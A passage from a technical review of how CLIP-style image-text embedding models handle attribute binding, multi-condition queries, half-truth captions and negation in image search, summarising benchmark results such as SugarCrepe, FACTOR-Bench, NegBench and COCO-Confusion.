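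| ARO, relations | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| ARO, COCO word order | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| SugarCrepe, added | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| SugarCrepe, replaced | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| COCO recall@1, text to image | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

The map reduced accuracy on ImageNet classification from 0.56 to 0.46 when it was trained on COCO and to 0.51 when it was trained on CC3M.

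*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that SugarCrepe takes its images and captions from COCO, so training on COCO may leak knowledge into the test. The map trained on CC3M avoids this problem. It gained 6 points on SugarCrepe's swaps, compared with 12 for the map trained on COCO.

The last column raises a further doubt. Without swapped captions in training, the map reached the same recall on COCO and most of the gain on SugarCrepe, but it scored below plain CLIP on word order. The swapped captions helped only with choosing captions, and there may be a simple reason. All of CLIP's image vectors share a large average component m, so the score splits into two parts:

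v · (A t) = m · (A t) + (v − m) · (A t)

The first part doesn't depend on the image. A map could learn to make it large for normal sentences and small for scrambled ones like "a red moped on a helmet man". This would raise ARO scores without matching words to pictures any better, and it would not change the ranking in an image search, because every image would get the same bonus. The synthetic tests don't have this weakness, since "blue cube and red sphere" is as normal a phrase as "red cube and blue sphere". But the model also chooses captions in those tests, and Koishigarina and colleagues did not test the map on pairs of images like those in *COLA*.

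### Unseen combinations and crowded scenes

The map also depends on which combinations of colour and shape appear in training. In the CLEVR test, a brown cube could appear beside a blue sphere in training and beside a red cylinder at test time. Koishigarina and colleagues also tried an older version of the task, in which some coloured shapes, such as brown cubes, never appeared in training. On that version, accuracy was 1.29% with the map and 0.25% with a fully fine-tuned CLIP.

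Uselis and colleagues explain this through the way CLIP builds its vectors. The vector of a scene is close to the sum of one vector for each object:

v ≈ u(orange square) + u(blue triangle)

On PUG:SPARE, sums of object vectors accounted for up to 84% of the variation in the image vectors and 92% in the text vectors. Replacing one object's vector in the sum with another's gave a vector that behaved like that of the edited scene. This additive structure is why a probe can recover each object's colour. If every object's vector were the sum of its colour and shape vectors, such as u(orange square) = u(orange) + u(square), swapping two objects' colours would not change the sum for the scene. All the information about binding is therefore in the difference between an object's vector and the sum of its colour and shape vectors.

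For CLIP, that difference doesn't seem to follow a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of the colours and shapes, then tested it on scenes made of objects it hadn't seen in training. The predicted vectors usually had the right colours and shapes, but for images they never identified the right objects more than 20% of the time. If each encoder has its own arbitrary difference for every combination, aligning the two encoders for orange squares would do little to align them for brown cubes. A larger network might find a rule that this one missed, though other kinds of predictor failed in a similar way.

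A dual encoder can learn such a rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small dual encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes, most of which were given as lists of symbols. With 400 possible objects, the models had to see about half of them before they could recognise the rest. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough, and accuracy on unseen objects was nearly perfect. These models represent each input as one vector and compare vectors by cosine similarity, although *Is CLIP ideal?* argues that no embedding space of this kind can represent both basic content and binding.

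Scenes with many objects are harder. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure how much of the pairing a vector contains in bits. If a viewer knows that a scene has an orange and a blue object, and a square and a triangle, two pairings remain, which is one bit of uncertainty. Six objects with different colours and shapes leave 720 pairings, or 9.5 bits. The measure is the share of this uncertainty that the vector removes:

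share = 1 − H(O | Z, F) / H(O | F)

Here H is the uncertainty about which objects O are present, given the list of features F and, in the numerator, also the vector Z. Huang and colleagues estimated H by training probes. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the share was 68% on CLEVR scenes, 48% on flat coloured shapes, and 40% and 46% on two sets of real photographs. The vector therefore holds some of this information for photographs as well as synthetic scenes, but about half of it is missing. These figures may overstate how much the search embedding holds, because the probed vector also included the average of the encoder's patch vectors.

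The results also depend on the type of probe. On scenes of 18 shapes, linear probes recovered only 0.8% of the pairing information from the summary vector of DINOv2, an image encoder. Probes that could multiply pairs of the vector's numbers recovered 38%. The success of linear probes on two objects therefore may not carry over to busy scenes, where a linear map would then have little pairing information to use. Probes that could read all the patch vectors recovered 94%, so most of the loss happens when the encoder condenses the patches into one vector. Huang and colleagues also point out that a probe measures what a decoder can extract, which the model's own scoring may be unable to use.

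### Relations and positions

None of the probes tested relational roles or spatial order. The map raised the ARO score on relations from 0.63 to 0.82, but that test includes captions, such as the one in which grass is eating, that a model can reject from the text alone.

On What'sUp, a benchmark of spatial relations such as "left of" and "under", CLIP scored 0.31, and the maps trained to bind attributes such as colour to objects scored exactly the same. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained the map on captions with wrong positions, using half of the benchmark and testing on the other half, it scored 0.54. CLIP's vectors therefore contain some information about position that ordinary cosine similarity doesn't use, although the model was still wrong almost half the time with this map.

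## Queries with several conditions

An image can fail a query by showing only part of what it asks for, as the adults' match did for "a child playing soccer". This is a simpler failure than attaching colours or roles to the wrong objects. A score that adds up the evidence for each condition can still rank such an image high, even though a query that joins conditions with "and" requires all of them to be met.

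### The weakest piece of evidence

Suppose e₁ to eₙ measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how clearly an image shows each of a query's n conditions. A conjunction is a query that requires all of them, so an image is only as good an answer as its weakest piece of evidence:

score for "and" = min(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

When every piece of evidence is 0 or 1, the minimum equals the product that we used to define relevance. The average, (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n, can differ from both. For the soccer query, we can compare two images by treating "child" and "soccer" as separate conditions and ignoring whether the child is the one playing. The first image shows a child close up and no soccer. The second shows a small, distant child playing soccer.

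| Image | Evidence of a child | Evidence of soccer | Average | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close-up of a child, no soccer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Small child playing soccer | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The average puts the wrong image first and the minimum puts the right one first. The harmonic mean lies between the two and also gets the order right. All three belong to one family, the power mean:

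M(γ) = [ (e₁^γ + … + eₙ^γ) / n ]^(1/γ)

An exponent γ of 1 gives the average, −1 gives the harmonic mean, and the result approaches the minimum as γ falls towards minus infinity. In this example the right image comes first for every γ below about 0.74, so to handle "and", a missing condition only has to lower the score more than it would lower an average, and a strict minimum isn't necessary.

Averaging also penalizes a missing condition less as queries get longer, because missing one of n conditions lowers the score by at most 1/n. An image that shows four of five conditions perfectly and lacks the fifth averages 0.8, so it would rank above an image that scores 0.7 on all five.

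For "or", an image needs to meet only one condition, so its score should be the maximum of the condition scores, not the minimum. Averaging does less harm here than with "and", since images that score higher on either condition do tend to be relevant, but it can still rank images wrongly. For "a cat or a dog", a photo of an obvious cat that scores 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog averages 0.5, which puts it below a photo of a fox that looks a little like both and scores 0.55 for each.

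### How CLIP combines two objects

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these rules CLIP's cosine similarity resembles, using the ViT-B/32 model and the COCO validation photographs, whose annotations list the objects in each picture. CLIP handled single objects fairly well, scoring a photo with the object above a photo without it 88% of the time.

They then wrote queries of the form "A and B" for pairs of objects and sorted the photographs into four groups: both objects, only A, only B, and neither. The group with both objects had the highest average score for only 60% of the pairs. For the rest, photographs with just one of the two objects scored higher on average.

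Across photographs, the score for "A and B" had a correlation of 0.82 with the average of the two single-object scores and 0.74 with the smaller of them. Most of the second correlation could arise because the average and the minimum of two numbers are closely related. If the two single-object scores followed unrelated bell curves, their average and minimum would have a correlation of about 0.86. A score that tracked only the average, with a correlation of 0.82, would then have a correlation of about 0.70 with the minimum, which is not much below the measured 0.74.

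Exchanging "and" for "or" hardly changed the order of the photographs. The rank correlation between the two orders, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.94 according to the paper's main text and 0.93 according to the caption of its chart. A trivial rewording gave 0.95. Replacing one of the objects, as in "bird and dog" for "cat and dog", lowered the correlation to 0.47 according to the text and 0.64 according to the caption. On either set of figures, the object names matter far more than the word that joins them. If the two objects' scores were unrelated, ranking photographs by the lower score for "and" and by the higher score for "or" would give a correlation of only about 0.5.

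An example in *Logic Unseen*, by Zhou, Tang and colleagues, fits this pattern. A larger CLIP model gave a photo of a man a score of 28.98 (the cosine times 100) with a caption that said he was holding "a spatula and a pan". Changing "and" to "or" raised the score to 29.44, while changing the spatula to a book lowered it to 24.94. Zhou and colleagues treat the "or" caption as an error, but in standard logic it is also true of the photo, because "A or B" holds when both do. A small rise in the score is therefore not a mistake in itself.

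The effect on search varies widely between pairs of objects. For a few "A and B" queries, Alshehri and colleagues counted how many of the first ten results were missing one or both objects. The AUC compares photos that show both objects with all the others.

| Query | AUC | Wrong images in the top ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat and dog | 0.85 | 0 |
| Bowl and cat | 0.86 | 1 |
| Dog and fire hydrant | 0.81 | 1 |
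| Car and cow | 0.92 | 5 |
| Fork and laptop | 0.83 | 8 |
| Bird and vase | 0.59 | 9 |
| Stop sign and bus | 0.60 | 10 |
| Carrot and orange | 0.61 | 10 |

Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since a collection of everyday photographs may hold fewer than ten pictures with both a fork and a laptop. A shortage of matching pictures can't explain the three pairs with an AUC of about 0.6, which is close to chance. One of those pairs includes the word "orange", which can also describe the color of carrots in a picture that contains nothing else.

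The same paper introduces FACTOR-Bench, in which the model chooses between two captions for one photo, so guessing would be right half the time. If the photo shows a car and no bicycle, the model should score "car" above "car and bicycle", and "car or bicycle" above "car and bicycle".

| Model | "car" against "car and bicycle" | "car or bicycle" against "car and bicycle" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 68.7% | 42.0% |
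| SigLIP 2 | 76.7% | 74.0% |
| NegCLIP | 96.0% | 53.3% |

Each column is based on only 150 examples, but NegCLIP's two results are far apart. NegCLIP, which was trained on swapped captions, rejected an extra object with near-perfect accuracy but showed no clear ability to handle "or". When the captions shared three objects and differed only in grouping, as in "(A and B) or C" and "(A or B) and C", CLIP was right 51.0% of the time.

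### What "and" contributes to the query vector

To see why the joining word matters so little, Alshehri and colleagues split the query's embedding into two parts. Let t_A and t_B be the embeddings of "a cat" and "a dog", and t the embedding of "a cat and a dog". Then

t = α t_A + ω t_B + r

The first two terms are the closest one can get to t by mixing the two concept vectors. They form the span part. The remainder, r, is at right angles to both concept vectors, so it holds whatever the concepts alone can't supply, including any effect of "and". For an image v with single-concept scores s_A and s_B, the query's score is

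v · t = α s_A + ω s_B + v · r

The span part can only produce a weighted sum, which is a weighted average up to a constant factor. Over 3,081 pairs of COCO objects, the first concept's share of the weight, α/(α + ω), was 0.52 for "and" and 0.53 for "or". This slightly larger weight puts the query's embedding closer to the first object's than to the second's, which is consistent with the bias towards first-mentioned objects that Abbasi and colleagues measured.

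Any preference for images with both objects therefore has to come from the remainder. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vectors for "child" and "soccer" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and that the query's vector is (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). The span part is 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.60 for the close-up of the child and 0.6 × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.54 for the small soccer player. To reverse that order, the soccer player image's third number must exceed the close-up's by more than 0.06/0.53, or about 0.11. The remainder can correct the ranking if the image encoder records "a child and soccer together" in that third number, but otherwise it adds noise.

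Alshehri and colleagues define the gain G as the remainder's share of the variation in scores across images:

G = Var(v · r) / [ Var(span part) + Var(v · r) ]

If the two parts are independent and normally distributed, the remainder reverses the order of a random pair of images with probability arcsin(√G)/π. A gain of 10% would reverse about one pair in ten, and a gain of 1% about one in thirty. The independence is only approximate, since Alshehri and colleagues found an average absolute correlation of about 0.31 between the two parts on 500 pairs of objects. They report that the gain is low.

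For "and" and "or" queries, ranking by the remainder alone places images that meet the query above the others more often than chance. But multiplying the remainder by a larger factor improved the results only marginally, whereas it helped a lot for "no X" queries. The remainder contributes a dot product, which can raise the scores of images along one fixed direction but can't compute the minimum of s_A and s_B. Alshehri and colleagues conclude that the minimum has to be taken outside the model, from separate scores for each concept.

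### Half-truths

When a score averages over conditions, adding a condition can raise it, which can't happen under a minimum. Probabilities follow the same rule as a minimum, so "a dog on a skateboard" can't be more likely than "a dog". CLIP often scores a description higher after a detail is added, even when the detail is wrong. Kargi and colleagues call a description with a wrong detail added a half-truth, and compare the error to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than a less detailed one.

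Rescaling vectors to length one helps to explain how adding a wrong detail to a query can raise its score. Suppose the embedding of "a log and zebras" were simply the sum of the embeddings of "a log" and "zebras", rescaled, and those two had a cosine of 0.7 with each other. The sum has length √(2 + 2 × 0.7), or 1.84, so if the separate queries score s_A and s_B, the combined query scores (s_A + s_B)/1.84, about 8% more than their average. If a photo of elephants by a log scores 0.25 for "a log" and 0.22 for "zebras", it scores 0.255 for "a log and zebras", which is higher than for "a log" alone. This happens whenever the wrong detail scores more than about 84% as high as the right one, and because CLIP's scores fall in a narrow range, a plausible wrong detail will often score that high.

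To build the test, Kargi and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-8B, split captions into noun phrases ("brown horse") and relations ("person riding horse"), without seeing the images. One noun phrase serves as the short, correct description. The model then alters another part of the same caption in one respect. It may change an object, an attribute or the relation, or swap who does what to whom. The altered part is appended to the short description with "and". The model passes if

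s(image, short description) > s(image, short description and wrong detail).

Language models sometimes write a "wrong" detail that is actually true of the image, so the October 2026 version of the paper adds checks against the images. Two models screened the candidates, then Kargi and colleagues inspected them by hand and kept only the clearly wrong details. This left 1,437 comparisons: 509 from COCO, 454 from COCO with a different language model writing the wrong details, and 474 from the web collection CC3M.

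On the first set, CLIP gave the short, correct description the higher score only 34.0% of the time, and NegCLIP did so 53.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. CLIP's figure was 27.8% when the added detail was a relation, which implies about 40% for objects and attributes. The March 2026 version, which used 25,606 comparisons without the manual check, gave somewhat higher figures of 40.6% for CLIP and 56.5% for NegCLIP.

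### Does CLIP just score longer text higher?

A result below 50% could mean that CLIP scores longer descriptions higher regardless of content. Kargi and colleagues checked this by adding a third description, which includes a correct detail instead of a wrong one. To pass, the model has to score the description with the correct detail above the short one, and the short one above the one with the wrong detail. A model that always scored longer text higher, or always scored shorter text higher, would fail every time.

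CLIP got all three in order 18.9% of the time, and NegCLIP did so 32.2% of the time. Random scores would get the order right 16.7% of the time, since three items have six possible orders. Even when CLIP rejected the wrong detail, it also rejected the correct one in 44% of cases.

These results show that CLIP separates right details from wrong ones poorly in this setting, but not how much of the failure comes from length. Other tests suggest that length alone isn't the cause. In FACTOR-Bench, CLIP scored "car" above "car and bicycle" 68.7% of the time, though the wrong caption was longer. In SugarCrepe's "added" test, CLIP rejected the longer, wrong caption 73% of the time. FACTOR-Bench adds any absent object from COCO's list, whereas a half-truth's detail is written to fit the scene. SugarCrepe's details are also plausible, but they extend a full caption, while half-truths extend a single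 noun phrase. CLIP may do worst when the description is very short and the wrong detail is plausible, because "a log" describes so little of a photo that almost any detail fitting the scene brings the text closer to a normal caption.

### Training on parts of captions

Kargi and colleagues' own model, CS-CLIP, got 76.4% of the half-truth comparisons right. It also put the three descriptions in the correct order 58.2% of the time, so its gain isn't just a new preference for short text. Its extra training loss works on caption parts. For image i with embedding vᵢ, a correct part uᵢ and its altered version wᵢ, the image's loss is

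−ln [ exp(vᵢ · uᵢ / τ) / ( Σⱼ exp(vᵢ · uⱼ / τ) + exp(vᵢ · wᵢ / τ) ) ]

This is CLIP's loss applied to phrases, with the altered part as an additional negative example. The sum over j covers the parts from all images in the batch.

Most of the improvement came from the altered parts. With the split captions but no altered parts, accuracy was 47.7% overall and 30.6% on relations. Adding the altered parts raised these to 76.4% and 79.2%. Putting similar alterations into whole captions worked about as well for relations (82.7%) but less well for objects and attributes (66.5% against 73.6%). When Kargi and colleagues trained only the text encoder, which would let a search engine keep its stored image vectors, accuracy was 62.5%.

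Some of CS-CLIP's gain is specific to the test. The same language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the wrong details for training and for the main test set. CS-CLIP's accuracy on relations fell from 79.2% to 63.4% on COCO comparisons written by a different model, Mistral. An automatic audit estimated that about a quarter of the supposedly wrong parts used in training were true.

### From choosing captions to choosing images

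The half-truth test compares texts for a fixed image, while a search compares images for a fixed text. When a score is split into a(t), b(v) and m(t, v) as before, the half-truth test depends on the text's average a(t) and on m, while the ranking of images depends on the image's offset b(v) and on m. If adding any detail to a text raised the scores of all images by the same amount, CLIP would fail the half-truth test, but its search results wouldn't change. Only the part of the failure that comes from m affects search.

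Kargi and colleagues' results allow a rough check. The table compares CLIP with NegCLIP, CS-CLIP and a version of CLIP fine-tuned on COCO without hard negatives. The middle column is the average score over seven tests in which the model must pick the image that matches a caption from among closely similar wrong ones. The last column is the average recall@1 for ordinary text-to-image search on COCO and Flickr8k.

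| Model | Half-truth accuracy | Picking the right image | Ordinary search, recall@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 34.0 | 38.6 | 62.7 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on COCO | 43.8 | 39.4 | 71.7 |
| NegCLIP | 53.8 | 38.5 | 65.9 |
| CS-CLIP | 76.4 | 39.8 | 71.7 |

CS-CLIP's half-truth accuracy is more than double CLIP's, but its accuracy at picking images is only 1.2 points higher, and it improves ordinary search by the same amount as plain fine-tuning. So half-truths are good evidence that CLIP's score doesn't treat added details as conditions, and CS-CLIP is better than CLIP for tasks that compare descriptions of one image. But neither finding helps much in predicting which image a search will return.

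### Searches with three conditions

*Rethinking Composed Image Retrieval Evaluation* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EDIR, a benchmark that tests search directly. Each query consists of a reference picture and a sentence that describes a change, such as the same dress in red. An image-editing model produced the gallery's 178,645 images. For each of the 5,000 queries, the gallery holds the target and three hard negatives made from the same source picture.

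Song and colleagues made these by applying two shared edits to a source picture, then further edits that differed from image to image. Each of the 800 "complex" queries specifies both shared edits and one of the others. A hard negative can therefore meet two of the three conditions and miss the third, in which case an average and a minimum give different results.

Song and colleagues examined failed searches by RzenEmbed-7B, an MLLM-based model that was one of the strongest they tested. On complex queries, models often returned images that met only some of the conditions. For one query, the top result had the jug, the sponge and roughly the right garage-like background, but the jug's handle wasn't black as the query required. If a model's score averages over the conditions, an image that fails one of them can still rank first. But a handle is also a small part of a picture, so the model may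 have missed its colour, and one example can't separate the two causes. Song and colleagues don't report how many errors were of this type.

The scores do not show that extra conditions made the searches harder. The ten MLLM-based models had an average recall@1 of 39.1% on complex queries and 36.9% overall, while three methods built on CLIP averaged 19.1% and 18.4%. Extra conditions give a model more chances to go wrong, but they also give it more information about which group of images is right, which may offset the added difficulty. The MLLM-based models had an average recall@3 of 66.8% on complex queries. A model that always put the target and its three hard negatives in the first four places, in random order, would have a recall@1 of 25% and a recall@3 of 75%. The MLLM-based models had a higher recall@1 but a lower recall@3, so they sometimes fail to find the group as well as the right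 image within it.

Song and colleagues also trained an MLLM-based embedder on 225,000 examples made the same way as the test. Its recall@1 on complex queries was 59.1%, compared with 49.0% for the best existing model. Some of the remaining misses are due to errors in the benchmark. In a hand-checked sample, 8.0% of the targets didn't match their query, and 7.3% of the hard negatives did match.

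## Negation

Some queries name something the picture must not contain, such as "a cat without a dog". A search engine can score pictures that show a dog higher, as it would for "a cat and a dog". It can also ignore dogs and rank the pictures by their cats alone, or it can penalise pictures that show a dog. Only a penalty reliably ranks cats without dogs above cats with dogs.

Suppose an embedding space has one dimension for cats, one for dogs and one for everything else. The image encoder outputs (3, 0, 4) for a cat on a sofa, (3, 2.5, 4) for the same scene with a dog, and (5, 2.5, 4) for a closer shot of the cat with the dog beside it. After the vectors are rescaled to length one, the cosines are as follows.

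| Response to the dog | Query vector | Cat alone | Cat and dog | Closer shot, cat and dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Ignore | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Penalise | (0.89, −0.45, 0) | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

When the query ignores the dog, the image of the cat alone still scores higher than the same scene with a dog, because the dog takes up part of the image vector's fixed length. But the closer shot scores higher than both because its cat is larger. The query that penalises the dog uses the vector for "cat" minus half the vector for "dog", rescaled, and it gets all the comparisons right.

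### NegBench

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) introduced NegBench, which has 18 task variants and 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. To make a search query, they took a caption and picked an object absent from its image but often seen with the things in it. They added a sentence such as "There is no x in the image" before or after the caption, then had a language model paraphrase the result. One query reads "The kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight."

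OpenAI's CLIP ranked the right COCO photo in its top five for 54.8% of the original captions and 48.0% of the negated ones, a drop of 6.8 points. Two CLIP models trained on other web collections dropped 7.6 and 7.7 points. The negated captions add a clause that is true of the right photo, so a model that ignored the clause would have scored the same on both sets.

In *Negation Through Affirmation*, Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) deleted the negated clause from negated captions. CLIP's recall@1 was 30.4% with the original captions, 25.0% with the negated ones, and 29.4% after the deletion. Most of the loss therefore comes from naming the excluded object. In an ordinary COCO gallery, where few images are confusing, ignoring that object nearly restores the original recall.

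Alhamoud and colleagues also generated 10,000 pairs of images that differed in whether one object was present, and used an object detector to check them. With these pairs in the gallery, recall@5 fell much further. NegCLIP lost 23.0 points, and ConCLIP, a CLIP model fine-tuned on negated captions, lost 18.0.

NegBench's other task is to choose the correct description of an image from four options, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Each description affirms something ("This image includes A"), denies something ("This image does not include B") or does both. On VOC2007, a collection of everyday photographs, CLIP was right on 82% of the questions where the correct description was affirmative and 3% of those where it was negated.

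A score so far below chance shows a consistent mistake. Suppose a photo shows a dog and no cat, and the options include "This image does not include a dog" and "This image does not include a cat". A model that ignores "not" will choose the sentence about the dog, because the dog is in the picture. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often chose sentences that denied a visible object. They call this tendency to ignore words like "no" affirmation bias.

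Alhamoud and colleagues compared image encoders with 86 million, 307 million and 632 million parameters and found that the larger ones did no better. SigLIP and a newer model, AIMV2, did not beat the CLIP baselines either. In 2026, Kim and colleagues found that the So400m version of SigLIP 2 still scored 23.9% on the COCO questions, slightly worse than guessing.

The medical test used chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. In the control task, the model chose between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and the same sentence with atelectasis instead. In the negation task, the alternative was "This image does not show Lung Opacity". Accuracy was 15.8 points lower on the negation task for BioMedCLIP and 33.2 points lower for CONCH, two models trained on biomedical images and text. Negation may not account for the whole drop, because the control task requires telling two conditions apart and the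 negation task requires judging whether one is present. A radiologist searching for scans with "no evidence of pneumonia" still needs the second ability.

### Conflicting baselines for CLIP

Published scores for plain CLIP on NegBench's COCO questions range from 16% to 39%. Most of the spread arises because "CLIP ViT-B/32" can refer to either OpenAI's original weights or an open reproduction trained on LAION-2B. Pokhrel and colleagues tested both. *TNG-CLIP* (Cai, Thomason and Rostami, 2025), which introduces a fine-tuning method, reports the lowest figure for plain CLIP.

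| Source | CLIP weights | Accuracy on the COCO questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alhamoud and colleagues | OpenAI | 39.2% |
| Alshehri and colleagues | OpenAI | 39.3% |
| Pokhrel and colleagues | OpenAI | 39.3% |
| Pokhrel and colleagues | LAION-2B | 24.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | LAION-2B | 24.4% |
| Cai and colleagues | Given only as "pretrained" | 16.3% |

The figure from Cai and colleagues is harder to explain. Their recall figures for CLIP are within a tenth of a point of those from Alhamoud and colleagues, so the two groups probably used the same weights and scored the questions differently. Cai and colleagues also report the lower question scores for the fine-tuned models that both papers tested. In the slides for *Seeing what's not there*, Aggarwal, More and colleagues report 30% accuracy for CLIP on negation questions. A gain in accuracy therefore means little without the baseline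 from the same paper.

### "No X" and "neither A nor B"

Some queries specify only what an image should not contain. Alshehri and colleagues compared the rankings for "a X" and "no X" over the COCO validation photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.94. For each "no X" query, they also measured how often a photo without X outscored a photo with it. A model that ignored X would rank the photo without X higher 50% of the time, but CLIP did so only 11.2% of the time. This is close to the 12% expected if CLIP treated "no X" as "X", since its AUC for detecting single objects is 88%.

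For queries of the form "neither A nor B", photos containing both objects tended to score highest. Photos containing neither object never had the highest average score for any pair. This follows from how CLIP averages the evidence for the concepts in a query.

### COCO-Confusion

Kim and colleagues designed COCO-Confusion so that a model can't do well just because confusing images are rare. They used COCO's object annotations to build 950 queries of the form "A car is present but no traffic light", and 1,740 that require two objects and exclude a third. Every image in a query's gallery shows the required objects, and 20% to 50% of them also show the excluded one. They checked the labels with an object detector.

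The measure is mean average precision. A random ordering has an average precision about equal to the gallery's share of correct images, so chance is between 50% and 80%, depending on the gallery. Ranking every confusing image first would still score about 31% in a gallery where half the images are confusing, and about 60% where a fifth are.

On the 950 simpler queries, nine plain models from the CLIP, EVA-02, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 families all scored between 61% and 63%. These scores are within the range for chance, so they don't show by themselves whether the models reward the excluded object or ignore it. Kim and colleagues used a method from *Seeing what's not there* that subtracts the direction of the excluded object from the query's embedding. This raised the scores a great deal, from 61.5% to 78.6% for SigLIP 2 So400m, so the original vector must have been giving the excluded object some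 positive weight.

Kim and colleagues' version of the subtraction seems to penalize the object, although they describe it as a way of ignoring the object. They subtract 1.9 times the component, so a query weight of 0.5 on "traffic light" becomes 0.5 − 1.9 × 0.5 = −0.45, which is a penalty. Adding a separate penalty based on the image's own similarity to the excluded object raised the score further, to 87.1%.

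### How rarely captions mention what is absent

People seldom describe what a picture lacks. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted negation words in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images often used to train CLIP-style models. Of its 414 million captions, 2.91 million (0.70%) contain one, and negation words make up 0.08% of all caption words.

In many of those captions, the negation does not describe the image. Examples include a recipe with the line "You will NOT fail with this technique" and a guide to changing a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings". The share of captions that name something missing from the image must be well below 0.70%, which fits with Kamath and colleagues' estimate of about 0.1%.

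Park and colleagues also tested CLIP on portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as glasses. For each attribute, CLIP chose between a prompt that affirmed it and one that denied it. Its balanced accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. On ImageNet, the same model chose the correct category from 1,000 options 73.4% of the time.

### A theorem about what training teaches

Kim and colleagues argue that even plenty of well-matched negated captions wouldn't teach a model to penalise. Their argument uses a simplified model in which each concept has its own direction, at right angles to the others. An image's activation α for a concept is positive if the concept is present and zero if it is absent. A query has a weight β on each concept. If two images differ only in that one also shows a dog, the query "a cat without a dog" scores them

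s(cat) − s(cat and dog) = −α_dog × β_dog

so the query ranks them correctly only if its weight on "dog" is negative.

The theorem looks at the part of the training loss that pulls a caption towards its matching images. If μ is the average of those images, the pull rewards a high value of

t · μ = β_cat μ_cat + β_dog μ_dog + …

No image that matches "a cat without a dog" shows a dog, so μ_dog is zero and the pull does not depend on β_dog. It therefore gives no gradient towards a negative weight. Because text vectors have a fixed length, any weight on "dog" would leave less for "cat", so the best weight is exactly zero. At that weight, the two images get the same score.

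The algebra is right, but the theorem leaves out the part of the contrastive loss that pushes a caption away from the wrong images. Let p_j be the probability that the model assigns to image j for this caption. In the same simplified model, before allowing for the fixed length, the full loss pushes β_dog downwards with strength

(p₁ α_dog,₁ + p₂ α_dog,₂ + …) / τ

where the sum runs over the batch and τ is the temperature. This is above zero whenever any image in the batch shows a dog. If the batch contains a photo of a cat and a dog that ties with the right photo, and its dog activation is 0.5, the push is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 25. If the photo instead scores 0.18 below the right one, the push is about 33 million times weaker. So training can teach a penalty, but it needs negated captions and confusing images in the same batch, and web data rarely supplies both.

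Kim and colleagues consider hard negatives in an appendix, where they treat a caption's vector as the sum of its words' vectors. The word "without" appears in every "X without Y" example, but any particular excluded object appears in few, so the model learns one adjustment for "without" that lowers the weights of all objects equally. A query that excludes dogs would therefore penalise a dog no more than a sofa, which the query doesn't mention.

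That conclusion depends on treating a caption's embedding as a sum of word vectors, but CLIP's text encoder is a Transformer, which can process "dog" differently after "without". In NegBench's analysis, a Transformer trained only on text separated captions by object and by negation. The sum may still describe a shortcut that models often learn during fine-tuning.

Two other assumptions matter less. Real CLIP images have some similarity to "dog" even when they contain no dog, as Kim and colleagues note, so the pull towards matching images slightly favours a positive weight, and only the wrong images can push it down. Also, two vectors of length one can't differ in only one dimension, which is why ignoring the dog was sometimes enough in the toy example.

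In the simplified model, a query vector can have a negative weight. For example, "cat" minus half of "dog" lowers the scores of images that contain dogs. The theorem therefore describes the effect of one part of the training, not the limits of what a vector can represent.

Some methods construct such vectors without training. *SpaceVLM* (2025) models a negated query as a region of the embedding space instead of a single point, then picks a direction to represent that region. Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar, in *Negation Matters*, build on its formula for combining the embeddings of the wanted and excluded concepts. Their setting for "no" and "without" makes the weight on the excluded concept negative only if the two embeddings have a cosine below about 0.62. At a cosine of 0.5, for example, the weights are 0.96 on the wanted concept and −0.08 on the excluded one. Pokhrel and colleagues list SpaceVLM's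 recall@1 on NegBench's COCO queries as 29.9%, against 25.0% for CLIP. Deleting the negated clause gives about the same gain, as one would expect from a gallery with so few confusing images.

### What the text encoder records

CLIP's text encoder detects negation words. In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) tested CLIP on pairs such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes", and it matched the image to the right sentence 68.6% of the time. To find out where the word "no" takes effect, they ran the encoder on the plain sentence but replaced its internal state at one layer and position with the state from the negated sentence. In the first few layers, only the state at the word "no" mattered. In the middle layers the effect moved to the last two positions, and in the late layers to the last one alone, from which the encoder produces its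 output. A few attention heads focused on the negation word equally when CLIP was right and when it was wrong, so the failure seems to come after the encoder has detected the word.

Sammani and colleagues measured how clearly CLIP's text encoder represents negation. They took 4,000 COCO captions, had a language model write a negated version of each, and trained a linear classifier to tell the original captions from the negated ones using the encoder's internal state at the end of the text. At the fourth layer, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time for all three CLIP models they tested.

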